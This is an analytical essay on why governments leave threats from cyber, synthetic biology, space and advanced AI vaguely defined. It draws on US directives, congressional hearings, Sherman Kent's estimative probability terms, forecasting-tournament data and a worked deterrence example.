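# Why Security Establishments Leave Emerging Technology Threats Vaguely Defined: Cyber, Synthetic Biology, Space and Advanced AI

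## What a threat definition is, and how to tell a vague one from a precise one

A state's security establishment consists of the defence ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies and national security staffs that assess threats for it. These bodies often warn of danger from a new technology years before they say what would count as an instance of that danger. In October 1997, for example, a US presidential commission on critical infrastructure warned of "a new geography, where borders are irrelevant and distances meaningless" (quoted in IT Law Wiki, an online reference work), in which an enemy could damage vital systems without facing the country's armed forces. The forecast was fairly good, but an official could not have used it to tell a teenager breaking into a power company's computers out of boredom from the kind of attack the commission feared.

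There are four main explanations of why this gap opens and can persist. The most charitable is that officials know too little about a young technology to define the threat it poses. Another is that vagueness deters, because an adversary who does not know what would provoke a response will act more cautiously. A less charitable explanation is that vagueness serves the agencies and coalitions that form around a threat, since they can use an undefined danger to justify their budgets and whatever else they need. Some of the vagueness may also be habit, as institutions see a new threat through categories they built for old ones and never define what is new about it. More than one explanation may apply to the same technology, perhaps at different times.

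Three technologies have histories long enough to test the explanations against.

- **Cyber** covers the use of computers and networks to spy on, disrupt or damage other people's systems. American officials were warning of it by the 1990s, and governments have since produced a great many definitions, including rival ones of cyberspace itself.
- **Synthetic biology** is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. The security worry is that someone could use its methods to make a dangerous pathogen, or to make an existing one worse.
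- **Space**, as a security matter, means the satellites that armed forces and civilians rely on for communication, navigation and images of the ground, together with the means of attacking them. Several states have shown that they can destroy a satellite, yet states have never agreed on what a space weapon is.

Advanced AI is the newest case, and governments are still writing its definitions.

### Warnings, labels, definitions and thresholds

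A threat definition is an official statement of what counts as an instance of a danger. It differs from a warning, which states that the danger exists, and from a label, which is the name people give it. People easily mistake a label for a definition because when everyone uses the same name, they seem to mean the same thing.

IT Law Wiki collects three definitions of the label "cyber threat". In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security used it for an identified effort, made without lawful authority, to access, alter or impair data or a federal system. An industry report on cyber resilience applied it to "potential cyber events that may cause unwanted outcomes". The British government's 2016 strategy applied it to "anything capable of compromising the security of" information systems, primarily by cyber means. If a hospital technician botches a software upgrade and brings down the patient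 database, this is not a cyber threat under the American definition, because nobody directed an effort at the data. It clearly is one under the industry definition, and probably under the British one, depending on what "cyber means" includes. A list of military cyber threats on the same page is broader still and includes hurricanes and a backhoe that cuts a fibre-optic cable.

Scholars have not done much better than officials. *Defining cyberwar* (Ashraf, 2021) cites a count by Hughes and Colarik in which 103 of 159 articles on cyberwar did not explicitly define it. Writers who do define it can disagree about whether it includes the most famous case in the field, Stuxnet, the malicious code that attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, defines cyberwar as any action by a state to penetrate another nation's computers in order to cause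 damage or disruption, which clearly includes Stuxnet. Thomas Rid, who takes his criteria from the nineteenth-century theorist Clausewitz, holds that an act of war must be violent, and he excludes Stuxnet because it lacked lethal force.

A threshold is the level of harm or capability above which a definition applies. The two can be stated separately, as they are in the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually known as PPD-41. The directive defines a "cyber incident" as any event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems or information. A weakness that nobody has yet exploited may also qualify. A "significant cyber incident" is one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or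 public health and safety.

How large a threat looks depends heavily on where the threshold is set. In March 2016 *Newsweek* ran a headline about 77,000 cyber attacks on the United States in the previous year. Harry and Gallagher (2017), in *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events*, traced the number to a federal reporting law that counted breaches of an office's acceptable-use policy as reportable incidents. Most of the 77,000 did no serious damage, and many did none. Harry and Gallagher then applied their own threshold to a different dataset of 3,900 cases in which attackers had flooded an organisation's servers with traffic. They scored each case by how much of the organisation it affected, how badly, and for how long. Five cases scored as severe enough that government involvement might be warranted.

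### Four questions and a test

A complete threat definition contains answers to four questions:

1. Which act or object does it cover?
2. How much harm or capability does a case need before it qualifies?
3. Who decides whether it qualifies?
4. What follows once they have decided?

Academic definitions tend to stop after the second question. Ashraf surveys the cyberwar literature and finds five variables that a definition needs: actions, actors, effects, geography and targets. These divide up the first two questions more finely than the list above does, but none of them concerns who decides or what happens next. A scholar sorting past events can reasonably leave those questions out, but an official responding to an incident needs them answered.

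A definition is operational if two officials, working separately from the same facts, would classify a case the same way, and if some action or duty follows from the classification. If the officials would disagree, the outcome depends on which of them handles the case, and nobody has much reason to find out whether the definition works unless something follows from the classification.

Suppose a defence ministry announces that hostile states may use underwater drones to threaten the country's undersea cables. The announcement contains a rough answer to the first question (drones, cables) and no answer to the other three. Two officials could disagree about whether a drone that passes over a cable is a threat to it, and the outcome would have no practical effect.

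Suppose instead that the ministry issues a rule defining a "cable incident" as an uncrewed underwater vehicle staying within 500 metres of a listed cable for more than ten minutes without prior notice. The duty officer at coastguard headquarters uses the sonar record to decide whether an incident has occurred. If she decides that one has, the cable's owner has 48 hours to inspect the line and the navy must send a ship. The rule contains all four answers, and any two duty officers with the same sonar record would reach the same result.

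They might both be wrong about the danger, though, because a precise definition can still be a bad one. A university's survey robot with a dead motor could drift beside the cable for twelve minutes and trigger a naval response, while a competent saboteur worked undisturbed from 600 metres away. The federal law behind the 77,000 attacks had a similar fault: a breach of an office's computer policy is fairly easy to recognise but is a poor sign of a national threat. Precision does help people find the mistake, because they can count the false alarms and misses and then adjust the definition, which they can't do with the ministry's original announcement.

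Real definitions usually fall between the announcement and the rule, as PPD-41 does. It is quite clear about what follows: the Justice Department, acting through the FBI and a joint cyber task force, leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence handles intelligence support. It is also fairly clear about who can start the process. Senior National Security Council committees can convene a coordination group, as can any two of the main agencies by requesting one. The directive is less clear on the second question. It came with a colour-coded severity scale from zero to five. SecurityWeek reported that under this scale a level-one event is unlikely to affect public health or national security, a level-three event is likely to have a "demonstrable impact" on them, and a level-four event a "significant" one.

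Harry and Gallagher applied the scale to the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which had made an unflattering film about North Korea's leader. They argued that some officials would rate the hack level one, as damage to one company's finances and reputation, while others would rate it level three, as an assault on free speech. If the United States had retaliated by force and North Korea had responded, the incident could have reached level four. PPD-41 therefore fails the two-officials test, but in one identifiable place. For most official texts, asking which of the four answers is missing is more useful than asking whether the whole text is vague.

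The third question deserves more attention than it usually gets. Under the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency that suffers a "major" incident must tell Congress within seven days. The affected agency itself decides whether the incident was major. CISA can suggest that designation, but the agency can reject it and may have its own reasons for doing so.

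### Three things a state can define

When officials talk about "defining the threat", they may mean defining their own state's operations, an adversary's act, or a duty they want to place on private parties. In the cable example, these would be the navy's rules for its own drones, the hostile drone near the cable, and the owner's duty to inspect. A state can define one of these precisely and leave another almost undefined.

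The most precise of the American cyber texts is about the state's own operations. President Obama signed the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a top-secret directive known as PPD-20, in October 2012. It separately defines intelligence collection through networks, defensive operations and offensive operations. The President has to approve an operation if the head of the agency that will carry it out judges that it is reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These are loss of life, significant damage to property, serious economic or foreign-policy harm to the United States, or significant retaliation against it. "Significant" and "serious" leave room for argument, but officials can still judge whether each of the four consequences is reasonably likely. The Trump administration rescinded the directive in August 2018, according to C4ISRNET's *Trump has scrapped a 2012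 policy on when to attack in cyberspace* (2018).

For an adversary's act, the fourth answer tends to be missing. When PPD-41 appeared, the *Washington Post* reporter Ellen Nakashima pointed out that it did not discuss whether the government should respond to a significant incident with sanctions, indictments or even public blame (quoted in CircleID's *United States Issues Cyber Incident Coordination Policy*, 2016). A foreign intelligence service could not learn from the directive what consequences an attack would bring, although an American company could learn which agency would help it.

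Private companies have reason to contest a definition that imposes legal duties on them. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), companies in critical sectors will have to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The hard part is defining which incidents qualify. According to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), the proposed definition is based on four kinds of impact, including a "substantial loss" of confidentiality, integrity or availability and a "serious effect" on safety and resilience. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) records companies' objections that this would flood CISA with reports of trivial events, and many wanted the rule to cover fewer firms. CISA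 published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final rule was still waiting for White House approval on 10 November 2026.

The companies' complaint is partly about breadth and only partly about vagueness, but it shows a pressure for precision that the other two kinds of definition mostly escape. A firm with a legal duty wants to know exactly when the duty begins and can press the point in public, while foreign hackers do not submit comments on how a significant cyber incident is defined.

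### Dual use

The first of the four questions is hardest to answer for dual-use technologies, which people can use for both peaceful and harmful purposes. All the technologies considered here are dual-use. Export control administrators use the term a little more narrowly. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the EU's legal definition of dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Controls based on this definition cover many harmless things, and SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the software in self-driving cars as an example.

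In biology the term has a different history. A 2004 report by the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research whose results someone could use to cause harm. The concern may be a published method alone, with no weapon or even a dangerous sample involved. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, the official idea of a biological threat widened in these years from technologies and lists of pathogens to scientific research itself.

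Dual use makes threats hard to define because the same laboratory technique can serve a vaccine team and a weapons programme. A drafter can base the definition on intent, which officials can rarely observe, or on capability, which also covers the vaccine team. The US government's 2014 policy on "dual use research of concern" combined a broad sentence with a list. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) quotes the sentence, which covers research whose results someone could directly misuse to create "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" for health, agriculture or national security, among other things. The list named 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Two officials could agree much of the time about what the list covers, but they would argue if they had only the sentence.

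Even with the list, institutions differed considerably in how they interpreted and carried out the policies on high-risk research, according to a spring 2024 survey of American biosafety and biosecurity professionals by Gillum and colleagues. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, had already concluded that the concept had failed in its purpose of clearly identifying the research that might need extra scrutiny. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits, and that many scientists may not recognise when their own work could be misused.

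### The limits of the public record

Most of the evidence about how states define these threats comes from the United States, which publishes many of its directives, invites comment on its draft rules, and has had some very large leaks. The shortage of Chinese and Russian definitions in the open literature is therefore only weak evidence that those governments have none.

Classified definitions may also be more precise than public ones, and PPD-20 is a rare case where this can be checked. The National Security Agency refused a request for the text from EPIC, an American privacy group, and the White House released only a summary (EPIC, 2013). The full document leaked in 2013. Its drafters marked each paragraph with a level of secrecy, which shows what they thought worth hiding. The definition of "malicious cyber activity", the closest the document comes to defining the threat, is marked unclassified.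 It is also extremely broad, covering any attempt, outside US law, to compromise or impair a computer system or the information on it, with no threshold of harm.

The secret paragraphs link an adversary's act to an American response. If an attack threatened imminent loss of life, or significant damage "with enduring national impact" to government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions, the Secretary of Defense could order defensive action abroad without waiting for the President, provided the action met a list of conditions. PPD-41, the public directive issued four years later, has no comparable provision. This is only one document from one country, but it suggests that when a public definition doesn't answer the fourth question, officials may have answered it and chosen not to publish the answer.

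## First explanation: too little is known to define the threat

Officials may decline to define a new threat because too little is known about it. People usually define a threat by comparing cases and working out what the serious ones have in common, but a new technology may offer almost no cases to compare. The presidential commission warned of attacks on vital systems in 1997. Ten years later, *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) said the attack on Estonia's websites that spring might be the first known sustained cyber assault on a state's critical infrastructure. Anyone drafting a definition in 1997 would therefore have had to rely largely on imagination.

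There may also be no agreed way to measure the danger, so a drafter who needs a threshold will be tempted to use whatever is easy to count. Analysts have long judged hostile groups by their funding, but funding is hard to translate into capability, and a group that spends it on outside help may become easier to detect. In biology, equipment and samples are easy to count, but a lot also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The uses of a technology also change. By 2012 a list of the ways into an organisation's network had to include its employees' smartphones, which would have seemed out of place in a definition written in 1997.

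A wrong definition can be worse than none, because people organise their work around it. Precision makes mistakes in a definition easier to find only if somebody keeps looking for threats that the definition leaves out. In the cable example, the saboteur at 600 metres would never appear in the duty officer's log, and the ministry might believe for years that it had dealt with the problem.

### The Sandia threat matrix

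Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, ran into these difficulties when they tried to measure cyber threats for the Department of Homeland Security. The department was assessing the networks of many civilian agencies and wanted threat estimates that did not depend on which analyst produced them, a requirement close to the two-officials test.

*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012) explains why cyber threats are hard to measure. Defenders can see an attack in recorded network traffic, but they have to infer how many people are behind it. Motivation and intent have no natural unit of measurement. Most existing models were little more than labels, such as "hackers", "script kiddies" and "nation states". These labels carry assumptions about an attacker's motives and resources, and defenders can learn little from them about what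 the attacker can do. Mateski and colleagues nevertheless believed the problem was "tractable".

Their main tool was a matrix that Duggan and colleagues had published in 2007. It sorts attackers, whether individuals or organisations, and not attacks. An analyst rates the attacker on seven scales. Three of them measure commitment: intensity (how much the attacker will risk), stealth, and the time available for preparation. The other four measure resources: the number of technical personnel, knowledge of computers, knowledge of physical systems, and the ability to get someone inside a restricted system. The matrix has eight levels, of which level 1 is the most dangerous. Four of them look like this:

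| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical personnel | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | One to several | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | One to several | Low | Low | Low |

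Few attackers will match a row exactly, so the analyst picks the closest. Duggan and colleagues did this for Joseph Konopka, an American who called himself Dr. Chaos and recruited followers through an internet chat room. His group apparently vandalised power substations, damaged communications equipment and set fires, at a cost of perhaps $3 million. Konopka said he had acted out of a sense of intellectual superiority, and the researchers rated his intensity as medium. The attacks took a medium level of knowledge, a few people and little preparation, and the closest match overall was level 6.

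The attackers in Estonia were harder to rate. In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and attackers then spent weeks flooding the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Duggan and colleagues placed the attacker somewhere in levels 1 to 3, near the top of the scale, but only on the assumption that a single organisation was responsible, which nobody had established. Anonymous posts on Russian-language sites had told ordinary people how to join in. A volunteer who followed those instructions for a week, alone and with little skill, would rate at about level 8, at the bottom of the scale.

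The trouble in this case came from too little knowledge, not from vague levels. An analyst using the matrix can say exactly what is missing (who did it, and whether they were working together) and how the answer would change the classification.

The matrix also shows the danger of defining early. Duggan and colleagues assumed that an attacker with only one to several technical people would not have high intensity, because such people are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. The matrix therefore has no level for a lone fanatic, though it seems to need one. Two analysts might also apply the scales differently, since "high" stealth is a matter of judgement. In 2012 Mateski and colleagues were still proposing a study of how novices would use the system. But thin evidence did not prevent people from writing detailed schemes, and US Strategic Command had produced a lexicon of cyber warfare in 2009.

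### "A serious possibility"

Intelligence analysts were arguing about how to express uncertainty before any of these technologies existed. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year, by the Soviet Union or its satellites, "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, as Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

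Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what odds they had meant by the wording they had all agreed on. Their answers ranged from about a 20 percent chance to an 80 percent chance. Ignorance of Soviet intentions explains why none of them was sure, but not why they chose a phrase that fitted all their views and hid the disagreement even from themselves.

A similar phrase probably did more harm ten years later. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable.

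Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem by tying phrases to numbers. "Probable" would mean 75 per cent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" 93 per cent, give or take about 6. They started with eleven grades of probability and cut them to five, because analysts' evidence could not support such fine distinctions.

Many of their colleagues resisted. Kent disparagingly called them the "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The poets also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted this, said he deplored it, and gave up on getting an agreed official vocabulary.

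Kent did make one large concession to ignorance. When an important event was neither certain nor impossible but the evidence did not support any odds, he wanted analysts to write "possible" with no adjective, so that readers would know the analysts were declining to give odds. This may be the best model of honest imprecision, but Kent thought that odds were usually difficult to estimate and rarely impossible. He suspected analysts of reaching for a phrase that seemed definite and yet "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

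*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that words such as "probable" and "unlikely" remained the norm in the decade after Kent's essay. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in some of its reports, under pressure from senior Pentagon officials who were tired of vague language. The agency asked 750 readers for their views, and most of the 128 who replied favoured the numbers. It kept using them until at least August 1977.

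The next push came after the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes proved badly wrong. The National Intelligence University has noted that the estimate used the language of confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty, and in 2007 the Director of National Intelligence issued analytic standards known as ICD 203. The revised version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives a percentage range for each of seven likelihood terms. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20. "Serious possibility" is not on the list. Analysts also may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence concerns the basis for a judgement and readers could mistake it for odds.

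### What rounding costs

The resistance to numbers rests partly on the claim that world politics is too complex for anyone to draw finer distinctions than loose words express. Friedman and colleagues tested this claim with data from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. They gave every forecast as a percentage.

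The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

They then rounded the forecasts to imitate verbal categories and scored them again. A phrase such as "we judge" implies only that an event is more likely than not, so a forecast of 90 per cent becomes 75 per cent, the midpoint between 50 and 100. The score is now 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. Rounding therefore improves the scores of overconfident forecasters and worsens the scores of those who could tell 90 per cent from 75. If a forecaster's 90 per cent events do happen nine times in ten, rounding raises the average score from 0.09 to 0.1125, which is 25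 per cent worse.

The table gives the average increase in error across the real questions. "Superforecasters" are the top 2 per cent of performers in each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories ("we judge") | 31.4% | 562.0% |
| Three categories (low, moderate or high confidence) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| The seven official US ranges of 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

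The superforecasters' figures are so large partly because their error was very low to begin with, and partly because of some extreme questions. But their median increase in error with two categories was still 141.7 per cent, so using only two categories discards a lot of information.

In the last row, using seven phrases with fixed ranges reduced the accuracy of the whole group of forecasters by less than one per cent. The poets could therefore have kept their words while losing little accuracy, provided that everyone agreed what the words meant. The method also understates the accuracy lost by using words, because rounding to a midpoint assumes that the reader knows the intended range. "Serious possibility" had no range, so a reader's estimate could have been 60 percentage points away from the writer's.

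The study has limits that matter for new technologies. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the data do not cover dangers that are years away. The forecasters were also volunteers. Friedman and colleagues simulated the effect of forecasting in words rather than asking anyone to do so.

### Uncertainty without vagueness

People are uncertain when they don't know whether something is true or will happen, whereas a statement is vague when its wording does not settle which cases would count. The forecast "there is a 10 per cent chance that within three years a hostile state will use malicious code to cut off power to a million homes for a day" is very uncertain but hardly vague. "Cyber attacks pose a grave danger" expresses no uncertainty, but it is too vague for anyone to establish afterwards whether it was right. Knowing too little is a good reason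 to give a low probability, a wide range, or Kent's bare "possible", but it is not in itself a reason to leave the event undefined.

Defenders of vagueness can fairly reply that analysts can only assign a probability to an event they have defined. The tournament's organisers had to write every question precisely enough for judges to record an outcome, so the study contains only events that somebody had already defined. Kent's board was also judging a defined event. Its members disagreed in 1951 about the odds of an attack on Yugoslavia, but they had a fairly good idea of what an invasion would look like. Under ICD 203, analysts should address the nature of an outcome as well as its likelihood and timing, and they can hardly do so for an outcome they cannot yet describe. The 1997 commission would have had to imagine something like Stuxnet before it could estimate the odds of it happening.

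The reply is a sound reason not to define dangers that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't excuse officials from defining the ones they already describe in speeches. An official who can warn a parliamentary committee about hackers causing a blackout can also specify the size and length of that blackout. An early definition may focus on the wrong feature, but officials can call it provisional and set a date for revising it.

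If ignorance keeps a definition vague, officials should be able to name the facts they lack, as Duggan and colleagues could with Estonia, and the definition should become more precise as incidents accumulate. Ignorance is a much weaker explanation where many incidents have occurred but the wording has not changed, or where officials have written a more exact text and classified it, as they did with PPD-20.

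## Second explanation: vagueness deters and keeps options open

Officials who could define a threat precisely may have a reason not to publish the definition. Strategic ambiguity means deliberately not saying which acts would bring a response or what the response would be. Its defenders believe an adversary who doesn't know where the line is will stay further from it.

On this view, a published line shows attackers how much they can do without provoking a response. It also commits the state to respond to anything above the line, even when responding would be foolish. *The Cyber Act of War Act*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that a low line would tempt adversaries to test it, while a high one would encourage attacks just below it. General Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command from 2018 to 2024, similarly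 said at a conference in March 2026 that fixed red lines would give adversaries a roadmap, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power*. Asked where the threshold for a military response lay, he replied "whatever the President says it is".

The other argument for vagueness is that it preserves flexibility. Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, gave one reason at a July 2016 hearing, which the House Oversight Committee published as *Digital Acts of War* (2017). Defenders who find an intruder in their network may do best to pretend they haven't noticed, so that they can watch it and steer it away from anything important. A public promise to strike back would make that harder. Singer also imagined a bullet that crosses the border from Mexico and kills someone. Americans would want to know whether the Mexican government had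 fired it on purpose before calling it an act of war, and a definition based only on deaths would not take that into account.

### When is a cyber attack an act of war?

Congress began pressing the Pentagon for a definition well before that hearing. Section 934 of the defence authorisation act for 2011 required a report on cyber warfare policy by 1 March 2011, and a Senate committee added thirteen questions. In one, it asked for "the definition or the parameters" of an act of war in cyberspace.

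The Department of Defense (2011) sent its answers in November, eight months late. It explained that "act of war" is a loose phrase and that the UN Charter refers to the "threat or use of force". It said some cyber activities could "without question" be a use of force, but the affected states would have to assess the context, effect and purpose of a particular activity to determine whether it qualified. The President would decide on any defensive response. The report gave no example of an act that would qualify and set no threshold of harm.

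Jordan (2016) recalls in *US Still Has No Definition for Cyber Act of War* that an unnamed defence official suggested that year that anyone who shut down the American power grid might get "a missile down one of your smokestacks". The published strategy left this out and promised only that the United States would respond to hostile acts in cyberspace "when warranted", as it would to any other threat.

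Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, wanted more than this, and on 9 May 2016 he and Senator Angus King introduced the Cyber Act of War Act. In a statement that day, which appears in Federal News Network's *The United States is constantly attacked in the cyber realm*, Rounds argued that defining a cyber act of war would help the military respond and would deter "bad actors" from attacking. He also called for a "clear and concise definition" in a newspaper article, to remove "dangerous ambiguity".

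His bill asked for less. The U.S. Senate's *Cyber Act of War Act of 2016* (2016) would have given the President 180 days to develop a policy "for determining when" a cyber action is an act of war, and to revise the Pentagon's Law of War Manual to match. The President would have had to consider whether the action's effects were equivalent to those of conventional weapons, and any "intangible effects of significant scope, intensity, or duration". As the Council on Foreign Relations article pointed out, a President could have complied by setting up a process to judge each case, and the Obama administration already had one. The bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and LegiScan's *Cyber Act of War Act of 2016* (2016) lists no later action. The Senate did put some of the bill's language into a defence authorisation bill, according to the Office of Sen. Mike Rounds' *Rounds Statement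 on Senate Passage of NDAA*.

Six weeks after Rounds introduced the bill, Thomas Atkin, an acting assistant secretary of defense, told the House Armed Services Committee that an act of war in cyberspace "has not been defined" and that officials were "still working towards that definition" (*Military Cyber Operations*, 2017). He used a different term, an "attack of significant consequence", for attacks the Pentagon was responsible for defending the country against. Officials would judge these by loss of life, physical damage, economic impact and the effect on foreign policy. PPD-20 used almost the same list for the consequences of America's own cyber operations.

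Representative Tulsi Gabbard asked whether an attack on the electrical grid would count under the factors if it left hospitals unable to care for people and some of them died. Atkin said he was not sure he "could answer a hypothetical like that". The committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, later asked about foreign espionage against a leading presidential candidate, and Atkin repeated the four factors without saying how they applied. The rule probably fails the two-officials test, since even the official explaining it could not classify either case.

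After a hearing that September, Marcel Lettre, the under secretary of defense for intelligence, told the Senate in a written answer that the President would decide "on a case-by-case and fact-specific basis", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Lettre added that the United States had not yet assessed any cyber activity against it as an act of war.

The table sets his answer beside Atkin's two and an earlier one from Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser.

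| Official | Label | What to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Koh, 2012 | Use of force | Death, injury or significant destruction; context, attacker, target and location, effects, intent |
| Atkin, June 2016, in person | Attack of significant consequence | Loss of life, physical damage, economic impact, foreign policy |
| Atkin, in writing | Armed attack | Injury or death, damage to property; context, attacker, target and location, intent |
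| Lettre, in writing | Act of war | Significant loss of life, injury, destruction of critical infrastructure, serious economic impact |

The labels and lists differ, and only two of the four rows explicitly mention economic damage. None of the lists gives an amount of harm or a way to weigh one factor against another. Koh and Atkin also left room for other, unnamed factors. The answers are much clearer about who decides (the President) and the range of possible responses, from diplomacy and indictments to military force, than about how much harm a case needs.

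A list like this can also change in meaning while its wording stays the same. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that Lettre's list left out election tampering. But in January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security designated the election system as critical infrastructure, so an attack that destroyed part of it could now fit Lettre's description.

Chris Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, gave the most direct defence of the case-by-case answer at the House Oversight Committee hearing in July 2016. He said states had not tried to define precisely what counts as an armed attack in other domains, and he saw no reason to treat cyberspace differently. In his view, "strategic ambiguity could very well deter most states" from approaching the threshold. When Representative Jody Hice complained that the United States had no definition, Painter disagreed and pointed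 to the factors, but Hice replied that the definition "was not clearly communicated to me".

NATO had taken a similar position by then. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. At their 2014 summit in Wales, the allies agreed that a cyber attack could reach the threshold of an armed attack and potentially trigger Article 5, but they did not say where the threshold was. Atkin's written answer to the House Armed Services Committee described the procedure as it stood in 2016. The victim would decide, case by case, whether a cyber attack was an armed attack. If it decided that it was, it could ask the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, for a collective response.

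Thornberry had asked what level of attack would be enough, since the press was reporting fairly constant cyber activity against Baltic and eastern European countries. Atkin knew of no decision on a threshold. Ambiguity has an added disadvantage for these countries, because with a public threshold they would know when to expect help, and an attacker would know when to stop.

### A worked example

An invented example shows when the argument for ambiguity works. An attacker chooses how much harm to do, in whole numbers from 0 to 80, and gains one point for each point of harm. If the harm reaches the defender's line, the attacker also incurs a penalty.

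Suppose the defender publishes a line at 50. An attacker who chooses 49 gains 49 and incurs no penalty. At or above the line, the attacker's best result is 80 − 100 = −20 if the penalty is 100, and 80 − 40 = 40 if the penalty is 40. Both are less than 49, so the attacker stops just below the line in either case, as advocates of ambiguity warn.

Now suppose the defender hides the line, and the attacker thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80. The attacker can do harm of up to 20 without risking the penalty. Beyond that, the chance of reaching the line is (harm − 20) ÷ 60, and the attacker's average result is the harm it does minus the penalty multiplied by that chance.

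| Harm chosen | Chance of reaching the line | Average result, penalty 100 | Average result, penalty 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 35 | 1/4 | 35 − 25 = 10 | 35 − 10 = 25 |
| 50 | 1/2 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| 65 | 3/4 | 65 − 75 = −10 | 65 − 30 = 35 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 − 100 = −20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |

With a penalty of 100, each extra point of harm above 20 gains the attacker one point but adds about 1.67 points (100 ÷ 60) of expected penalty, so the attacker stops at 20. With a penalty of 40, each extra point adds only about 0.67 points of expected penalty, so the attacker goes to 80. Hiding the line therefore cuts the harm from 49 to 20 in the first case and raises it from 49 to 80 in the second. The attacker is indifferent at a penalty of 60, so ambiguity helps only when the attacker fears a larger one.

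The defender could also have held the attacker to 20 by publishing a line at 21, if the attacker believed that crossing it would bring the penalty of 100. But few attackers would believe a threat to punish such minor harm so severely. Ambiguity gives the defender some of the benefit of a low line without having to make that threat.

The attacker responds to the penalty it expects. If it thinks the defender has only a 40 per cent chance of identifying it, a penalty of 100 counts as only 40, and ambiguity backfires. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cares only about its average result. A more cautious attacker might stop at 20 even when the penalty is somewhat below 60.

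Singer told the House Oversight Committee that China, Russia and Iran could do many things in cyberspace that they don't do, largely because the United States can hit back by other means. For lesser attacks, attackers apparently feared little penalty. Sean Kanuck, the national intelligence officer for cyber until that May, quoted a 2016 intelligence assessment that many actors remained undeterred, partly because of "the lack of significant consequences". Singer gave the example of the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which he called the first proven takedown of its kind, and said he had seen no consequence for it so far.

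Kanuck also said that states had intentionally designed most of their operations to stay below the threshold of an armed attack. This counts against the claim that publishing a line invites such behaviour, since states were doing it without one. A defender of ambiguity could reply that they would have gone further if they had known exactly where to stop. Nobody can check this, but the record fits the example fairly well. Ambiguity may have helped to prevent the worst attacks, where retaliation was believable, but it did little to prevent the rest.

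### Weak signals, planning and indecision

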